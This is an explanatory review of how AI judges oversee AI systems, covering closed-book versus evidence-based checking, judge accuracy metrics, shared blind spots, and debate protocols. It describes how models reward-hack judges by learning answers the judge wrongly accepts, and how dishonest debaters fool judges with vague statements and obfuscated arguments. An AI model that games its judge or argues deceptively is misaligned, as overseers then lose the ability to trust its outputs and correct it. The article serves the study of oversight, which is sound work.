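# Closed-book and open-world verification in AI oversight: when a judge relies on what it knows and when it consults outside evidence

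## What does it mean for a judge to check with or without outside evidence?

Overseeing an AI system requires a judge, which can be a person or another model, to decide whether the system's outputs are right. Developers use the judge's verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward a model during training. The judge can rely on what it already knows and what others tell it, or it can gather outside evidence, for instance by searching the web or running code. That choice affects which mistakes the judge can catch, and it arises in all the main methods of oversight.

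Suppose a model writes a paragraph that says Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1884, and adds a one-line Python program, `sum(range(1, n))`, meant to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. Roosevelt was actually born in January 1882, and `range(1, n)` stops one short of n, so for n = 3 the program returns 3 instead of 6. A judge working from memory may know the right date, or may find 1884 plausible and let it pass, since nothing else in the paragraph will show that it's wrong. The program is easier to check, because a judge that knows Python can find the error by reading the code carefully. A judge with access to outside evidence can look up the date in a biography and run the program with n = 3.

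In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) report a real case similar to the wrong-date example. A model answered that Erica Campbell sang a television theme song. Judges without search accepted the answer, but a judge that could search the web found sources naming Melonie Daniels and rejected it.

In a *closed-book check*, the judge relies on the question, the output, any arguments that others offer and what it can recall from training, without looking anything up or running anything. In an *open-world check*, the judge also uses evidence that comes from neither itself nor the parties it is judging, such as search results, a program's output, the state of a computer environment, a proof checker's response or an experiment.

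A judge that checks an output y to a question x without outside evidence gives a closed-book verdict J(x, y), which is 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it. An open-world verdict is J(x, y, e), where e is the outside evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) can use both on the same answer. The judge first gives J(x, y) and a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is too high, the system searches the web, adds the results to the judge's prompt as e, and asks for J(x, y, e). If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains. Arguments from the parties being judged do not count as e, however long or detailed they are.

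Adding e does not remove the judge's memory, so an open-world verdict may still rest on that memory. Some experimenters try to prevent this. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), three small models judge scientific claims from the same five retrieved sentences. The models are told to use no outside knowledge and to answer "Not Enough Evidence" when the sentences don't settle the claim. But a model may not be able to ignore its memory on request.

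### Where the terms come from

The term "closed-book" comes from research on question answering. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, trained a language model called T5 to answer factual questions with no text to consult, and compared this to taking a closed-book exam. A system that can search documents is open-book. On a set of real web queries, their best closed-book model scored 35.2%, against 41.5% for the best open-book system in their comparison. They also noted that open-book systems usually give some indication of what they consulted, while their own model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Lower accuracy and invented answers are also concerns for a judge that checks without outside evidence.

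*NanoKnow* (2026) compares closed-book and open-book answers from a family of small models. Every model improved a lot when given a relevant passage, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models, which had memorized more. So the value of outside evidence presumably depends on how much a judge already knows.

Researchers who study judges draw nearly the same distinction under other names, and the small differences cause confusion. In work on self-correction, "intrinsic" correction relies only on the model's own feedback, while other methods use external information. In work on grading, a reference-based judge receives an answer taken as correct, called a reference answer, and a reference-free judge does not. The reference-free prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) is a simple closed-book check, in which the judge sees a mathematics problem and a proposed solution and gives a final yes or no.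 But the SAGE judge that caught the wrong singer searches the web, and its designers also call it "reference-free".

A newer pair of names is large language model (LLM)-as-a-judge and agent-as-a-judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the former as a judge with a fixed set of material. According to the survey, that material may lack facts the judge doesn't know and states of the world that no text recorded, such as whether a file exists after an agent claims to have saved it. An agentic judge can look for this missing information. But the survey's definition of agent-as-a-judge also covers judges that only read and respond to each other's critiques, which need not bring in outside evidence. *SAFE* (2026) uses another pair, judge and verifier, where the verifier tests each intermediate step of an answer against supplied text.

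### Four methods, and why the judge is weak

Four methods of oversight depend on whether the judge consults outside evidence. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, in the hope that each will expose flaws in the other's case. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

In *self-critique*, a model reviews its own output. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2024) divides the usual procedure into an initial response, feedback on that response, and a revision. In a *consistency check*, which needs no revision, the overseer asks the same question several times, or asks logically related questions, and looks at whether the answers agree.

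*Reward modeling* uses verdicts as a training signal. One model scores outputs, and another learns to produce outputs that score higher. When the scorer is a general-purpose model acting as judge, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When the scorer is a program, such as an answer checker or a test suite, it is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran both on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their model judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes, such as 0.75 for six out of eight. Their answer checker compared the final answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

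In much of this research the judge is deliberately weaker than the model it judges, because the problem is how to oversee a model when no stronger, trustworthy judge is available. If there were one, developers could simply ask it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, in which scalable oversight means supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Kenton and colleagues give a practical version, in which a laboratory uses its previous model to judge the next one during training. Their judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that human labels are expensive and machine labels are brittle, so a strong supervisor may be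 unavailable even where one could exist in principle.

Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from experiments with stand-ins for the future overseer. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reported no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

A weak judge has a particular reason to use outside evidence: as the model it judges improves, that model's wrong answers may get harder to spot and its arguments more persuasive. Running a test on a given program, for example, gives the same result no matter how persuasive the program's author is.

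Each method has a closed-book version, an open-world version, and intermediate versions. In the last of these, outside material affects the outcome, but the judge either cannot consult it freely or consults it only for some answers.

| Method | Closed-book version | Intermediate version | Open-world version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Debaters argue from memory and reasoning; the judge reads only their arguments | Debaters quote from a source that the judge cannot read (information asymmetry) | The judge or a neutral tool tests the debaters' claims by search, execution or proof |
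| Self-critique | The model reviews its answer with no new information | The model learns whether its answer was correct, then revises | The model revises after seeing search results, an error message or a proof checker's response |
| Consistency check | The overseer compares repeated or related answers with each other | Disagreement among answers triggers a lookup; agreement does not | The overseer compares every answer with retrieved documents or a program's output |
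| Reward modeling | A model judge scores outputs from stored knowledge (RLAIF) | A model judge compares outputs with a reference answer | A program checks the answer or runs tests (RLVR) |

The intermediate version of self-critique is used mostly in research. Kamoi and colleagues class it as unrealistic because anyone who already had the correct answers would not need the model to find them.

### Who chooses the evidence, who supplies it, and whether it is new

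When a judge has access to evidence, it matters a great deal who decides what to look up. The SAGE judge writes its own search queries. It writes the first from the question alone, without assuming that the candidate answer is right, but later queries look for whatever it still needs to verify that answer, so the answer influences the rest of the search. In the study of scientific claims, a fixed retrieval program chose the sentences, and neither side had any say. It is worrying when the party being judged chooses the evidence.

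*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example that shows the danger of letting the model choose what gets checked. A model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer can check individual speaker and room requirements against fixed records. Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. If the organizer checks one requirement at random, the chance of finding the conflict is 1 in 20, and checking ten different ones at random raises it to 1 in 2. If the model chooses, it can offer only the 19 requirements the schedule meets, and the organizer learns almost nothing even though every record is genuine.

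Choosing evidence and supplying it are separate jobs. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the human selects and carries out each check, and the model supplies the details the human asks for. An answer that only clarifies the model's argument may guide later checks but does not itself count as evidence. Experiments on consultancy with human judges by Michael and colleagues (2023) show why this rule is strict. By Zhang and colleagues' account, many errors in those experiments arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A neutral supplier, such as a proof checker or an official record, has no stake in the verdict. Quotations in a debate fall between evidence from the model and evidence from a neutral supplier, because the words may be authentic but the debater chooses them.

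Checks also differ in whether the evidence adds new information. You et al. distinguish between tools that bring in facts from outside the judge's memory and tools that make existing material easier to inspect, for example by cropping an image or searching a long log. Cropping an image adds no information, but it may help the judge see far more. Running code is harder to classify. The output of `sum(range(1, n))` follows from its text, so a perfect reader would not need to run it. It still makes sense to call the run an open-world check, because the interpreter produces the result and the judge's misreadings cannot affect it.

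Outside evidence can also repeat what the judge has already worked out. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a model judging whether formal mathematical statements matched the informal ones they were meant to express. Adding evidence from the proof checker Lean to the judge's prompt barely changed its accuracy, which was 0.840 with the evidence and 0.845 without it. Lean's evidence counted against 47 statements, and the judge had already flagged 40 of them. The evidence was correct for five of the other seven, so it was usually right where it differed from the judge, but it seldom differed.

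### Measuring how good a judge is

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with labels they trust. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the judge accepts, and a *false negative* is a right output that it rejects. Mechanical checks make these errors too. Roberts and colleagues inspected 150 answers that an automatic comparison with reference answers had marked wrong, and found 20 that differed from a reference answer only in phrasing and another 20 that were acceptable but missing from the reference list.

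Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, 80 of them right:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 76 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 12 (false positives) | 8 (true negatives) | 20 |

The judge's accuracy is (76 + 8)/100, or 84%, only slightly better than the 80% it would score by accepting every answer. It accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 60%.

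The *F1 score* combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are right (76/88), with recall, the share of right answers that the judge accepts (76/80). It equals 2 × 76/(2 × 76 + 12 + 4), or about 0.90, while the accept-everything judge gets 0.89. F1 hides the problem because it doesn't count true negatives. It also depends on which class is treated as positive. With rejection as the positive class, this judge's F1 is only 0.50. *Macro-F1* averages the two classes' F1 scores, which gives 0.70.

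*Balanced accuracy* averages the judge's success rate on right answers with its success rate on wrong ones. The judge above accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675. A judge that accepts everything scores exactly 0.5. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for this measure when the purpose is to compare models. If a new model is 10 percentage points more accurate than an old one, this judge's acceptance rate rises by only 0.35 × 10, or 3.5 points. The multiplier, 0.95 − 0.60, is Youden's J statistic (unrelated to the verdict J), and balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the best one 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

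Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Moving the acceptance threshold trades false positives against false negatives, and the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Two other measures are common for yes-or-no verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which Badshah and colleagues use for SAGE, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and is 0.41 in the example. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues prefer, uses all four cells of the table and is 0.43.

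Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, which is reasonable for comparing models but less so for training them. A model trained on a judge's rewards can learn to give answers the judge wrongly accepts, which is called reward hacking. The false positive rate measured before training may then be much too low. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the Matthews correlation throughout training and treat a fall in it as a sign of hacking. Zhang and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, a limit on the chance of accepting any false claim, whatever the model answers. A judge's average score on a test set does not provide such a limit, but the organizer's random choice of requirements does for the schedule, as long as the organizer reads the records correctly or the limit allows for misreadings.

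## How well can a judge grade answers it could not have given itself?

An average score can hide which questions a judge gets wrong. Suppose a closed-book judge grades perfectly on the 80% of questions it could answer itself and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, even though its verdicts on the hardest fifth of the questions are no better than coin flips.

When a judge oversees a stronger model, the most important questions are those the judge can't answer itself. Suppose the judge can answer 80 of 100 questions, and two models both answer those 80 correctly. Model A gets the other 20 wrong, and model B gets them right. The judge accepts about half of each model's answers to those 20, so it scores both models at about 90%, even though A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 100%.

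Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how closely real judges match this description. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if any part was wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear verdict.

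Five of the models then acted as judges on the same questions they had already answered, so the results can be split by whether the judge's own answer was correct. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the human graders when it had to pick the correct response out of two. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In each cell, the first number covers questions the judge had answered correctly and the second covers questions it got wrong.

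| Judge | No reference answer | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had missed. Comparing responses with its own answer made GPT-4o even worse on those questions, because that answer was wrong. A correct reference raised GPT-4o's score from 0.30 to 0.83, a larger gain than we would expect if answers to hard questions were simply hard for anyone to grade. The split between questions a judge could and could not answer is rough, because each model answered each question only once and might have succeeded on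 another attempt.

A good reference can also make up for a weak judge. When the judges graded one response at a time, the small Qwen model with human-written references reached 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on those it had missed. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, reached 0.52 and 0.13.

Whether a reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked nearly as well as human-written references when given to all five judges (0.61 against 0.69). References that people had edited to contain a mistake gave 0.21, well below the 0.46 judges reached without a reference. So someone still has to check the references. Of the 40 machine-written ones that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

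### What a reference answer changes

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers match, which is usually much easier than solving the question. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap judges gave the same exam scores as expensive ones when the marking guide contained the official answer. Without the guide, the judges had to work out the answers themselves, and their scores rose and agreed less with each other. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 models designed for quick decisions. With a reference answer, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, a test of telling correct responses from incorrect ones, and did not differ significantly from a frontier Claude Opus judge.

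Even newer, stronger judges need a reference answer when they can't work out the answer themselves. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median of some measurement was across a group of devices. A program had computed the answers from 45,441 experimental records, and no judge is likely to have memorized such figures. With the computed answer in its prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed almost perfectly with the truth (a kappa of 0.982). Without it, kappa fell to 0.557. Providing up to eight passages from the literature raised this only to 0.576, since a few passages can't establish a median over hundreds of devices. Two small judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, fell to 0.087 and 0.112 without the answer.

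A reference answer helps a judge only when the question has one correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with relevant source knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. But it concludes that a reference makes grading worse when it is only one of many acceptable outputs, as with a summary. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, one small judge scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist on a test of following precise instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that even when there is one right answer, a judge may disregard a reference that conflicts with its stored knowledge.

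Judges without reference answers are often too lenient. Working in three languages, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer (*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*). Without one, the judges accepted too many wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and on a sample also graded by people, the changes generally brought the judge closer to the human grades. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests that judges are lenient because most responses look strong when read in isolation.

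Stronger judges may err in the other direction. Without the computed answers, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of the right answers about solar cells and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Because only about a fifth of the answers were right, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, and the judge put overall accuracy at 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%. That total alone would make its individual verdicts seem far more reliable than they were.

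### When the judge and the author share a mistake

A judge can do worse than guessing if it has learned the same mistakes as the model it is judging. In the example of models A and B, suppose the judge accepts an answer to a hard question only when it matches the judge's own answer, which is always wrong. It rejects all 20 of B's correct hard answers and gives B a score of 80%. Model A gets all 20 wrong, but if 60% of its answers match the judge's, the judge accepts 12 of them and gives A 92%, ranking the worse model higher.

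That 60% is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the key for grading the others, as in the example, overrated models weaker than that model and underrated stronger ones.

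Real judges usually read the answer before deciding, so they need not be this rigid, but they still favor models that make similar mistakes to their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade other models' written answers without reference answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored a smaller model from its own family at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although the smaller model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 41% to Llama's 51%.

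To test whether this was a general pattern, the researchers measured the similarity of two models as (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp). Here c_obs is how often the models' answers agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if they kept their accuracies but erred independently. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Controlling for accuracy weakened the relationship, but it remained significant for every judge.

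In the solar cell experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers, using six systems. One of them retrieved nothing and relied on the model's memory. It was right only 4.2% of the time, yet the Qwen3-14B judge ranked it first and accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers. A likely reason is that the judge shared the answering model's memory, although this judge was lenient with the other systems too.

Using several judges instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic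 and xAI were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4. Panels that mixed frontier and small judges had more varied errors, but on one of the two datasets the three frontier judges alone gave a more accurate majority verdict than the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%.

Judges can also share errors across a whole type of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, looked at right answers about the capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. Five judges, set to accept only answers they were very sure of, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers by majority vote. The judges knew something about these capitals, and one gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic. But they had similar doubts about this kind of question, so voting did not remove the error.

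Judges may also agree because they respond to the same surface features, such as confident prose and neat formatting. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three frontier judges score the output of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. One output was an investor pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, though China had banned such businesses in 2021. The researchers then had the judges write down relevant knowledge and possible biases before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. So at least one judge had relevant knowledge in memory that it didn't use the first time.

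Across a larger set of outputs, this procedure reduced agreement between the judges by 21% to 34%, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that the original agreement was superficial. That is plausible but not established, because they had no human grades to show which scores were better, and part of the drop may have come from judges using different scoring guides. When each judge wrote its own guide, giving them the same five headings raised the average correlation from about 0.24 to 0.62. They also found that the judges ranked the 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less on single outputs (0.72). Averaging over 100 tasks would produce some gap anyway, but it is still a warning for RLAIF, which rewards single outputs.

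### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers contain the evidence needed to check them. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order will need 23 divisions to reach 83, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. To check a completed sudoku, a judge confirms that the clues are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. It can do this even if it could not solve the puzzle itself and the solver is much cleverer.

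A judge can grade an answer it could not have given itself when it knows what a right answer must satisfy, can see everything needed to test it, and can carry out each step reliably. The last condition is harder to meet for longer arguments. A judge with a 2% chance of misjudging each step will get through a 50-step argument without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50), if its mistakes are independent. Whether a judge can check an answer also depends on what the answer claims. If a model proposes a delivery route through 50 cities, a judge can easily add up the distances and confirm the total, but it can't tell from the route alone whether a shorter one exists.

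Isolated facts, such as Roosevelt's birth date in the earlier example, meet none of these conditions because the answer contains nothing to test. A judge that doesn't know the fact must look it up or trust the author.

Many real answers combine steps a judge can check by reasoning with facts it has to know. One finance question in *No Free Labels* concerns telephones on a two-year lease that costs $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The model answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over two years, charges nine months of it ($7,875) to the first accounting period, and subtracts the $3,000 already paid to leave $4,875 owing. A judge can check all the arithmetic without knowing any accounting. But the method is right only because the accounting standard allows a simplified treatment for low-value items, and the judge has to know that rule to grade the method.

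This may be partly why the judges in that experiment graded so poorly on questions they had answered wrong themselves, even though many of the questions called for calculations. Their agreement with human graders should have fallen much less if following a solution were generally enough to grade it. These were older models, and a stronger judge may follow a solution better.

The solar cell experiment allows a more direct test with a recent judge. One of the six systems answered by querying the database of device records. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the question and the final answer, it accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers. When it could also read the queries and their results, it caught errors such as using a mean instead of a median, or counting tin-lead cells in a search for lead-free tin cells. It still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the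 computed answer.

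## Does debate help a judge who cannot look anything up?

A judge who misses an error when reading alone may still recognize it once someone points it out. Debate depends on this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game between two equally capable models:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
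4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

One of their examples is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments instead of listing every advantage of both places, and the judge only has to settle the last point.

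Honesty should win a debate because a liar has to defend every part of a false case, while the opponent needs to refute only one. If the two models are copies of each other, the opponent should also be able to find any flaw the liar is hiding, so the safest opening answer is one without flaws. Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they leave it to experiments to show where that holds.

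### What the complexity result assumes

To estimate how much debate could help a judge, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, this judge computes H(q) for a question q, which covers the class of problems called P. If one model can offer a supporting argument x, the judge can confirm a "yes" whenever there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1, which covers the class NP, which includes P. If an opponent can then reply with y, the answer is yes when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve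 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count, and says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The 15 is right, so Bob challenges the 11. She splits that range in two, Bob again picks the half with the wrong count, and after about seven splits they are arguing over a single number, say 91, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The same debate about the primes below 2^100 needs about 100 splits, although counting them one at a time would take longer than the age of the universe.

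But Bob can win only if he knows every time which half is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge never makes a mistake on a small step. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy for debates with people.

The theorem also covers only questions whose answers follow from the question itself. No amount of computing can derive Roosevelt's birth date from the words "When was Roosevelt born?" Similarly, Irving and colleagues note that two models can't usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever shows the coin. In their experiment, the judge did see evidence, as an honest and a lying debater took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them, and the judge saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge's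 accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when the debaters chose them.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tried the game with human debaters and judges on physics questions, among others. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, most of which the researchers countered with new rules. For instance, some debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater with no knowledge of the later arguments. They had no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, though both know the conclusion is wrong.

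Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves factors exist, but can't say which half of the claim is false. Whichever half the two debate, the dishonest debater splits it again. An honest debater who could always pick the false half could factor the number.

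Barnes and Christiano doubt that this exact case would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that the proof behind the test is much easier to inspect than the search for factors. The physics arguments worry them more. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that an honest person might make, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but has only about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the subclaim with another one chosen the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to "prove" almost anything.

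An obfuscated argument looks to the judge much like a long honest one. One debater says the argument is sound, the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge inspects is correct. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who inspects 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The honest debater may also be unable to write out its case in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that a person can follow may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own computation is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify step by step.

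*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) responds by changing the critic's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim a human can judge. Alice scores only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and her score is proportional to the size of that error.

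Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same one level down, he is off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw that she can't find either.

This protection makes debate harder for an honest Alice, because her argument has to be *stable*. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. When two-thirds of studies favor a drug, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. When a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, an error in any one of them overturns it, so ρ is 10. The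 theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate d levels deep. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the fragile one. If no stable argument exists, Alice may lose even though she is right, but Bob can still beat false arguments, so the protocol's failure in that case is to reject true claims rather than accept false ones.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on his extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. So the result is most convincing for debates that split a claim into very few parts at a time. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. Both this theorem and the 2018 one assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly.

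### The first broad test

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran debates on nine tasks, each with two possible answers per question. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not read. In five "closed" tasks, which covered mathematics, logic and general and scientific knowledge, the debaters and the judge were given only the question. The ninth task added images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

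Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicted it. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative. When only the debaters could read the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, although letting the judge read the article worked better still. On the closed tasks, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than they had alone. Debate therefore helped most clearly when the debaters gave the judge text it lacked, and it did little when everyone could see the question.

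In practice, the stronger model would choose which answer to defend, so the researchers tested that too. On the closed tasks it chose correctly 84% of the time. As a consultant, arguing without an opponent, it convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Since accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake in training, this result is more encouraging for debate than the overall accuracy.

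### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) examines cases where the judge can see everything. A proposer wrote and defended a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decided for itself whether to agree. Neither was assigned a side to defend. A weaker judge then labeled the solution right or wrong. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

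The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers scored the judge's verdicts against hidden tests or the exact target grid, which the judge never saw. The table shows the change in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The last two columns give the figure without a critic and then with one. The share of wrong solutions accepted is an estimate based on the paper's error counts and each proposer's solve rate.

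| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
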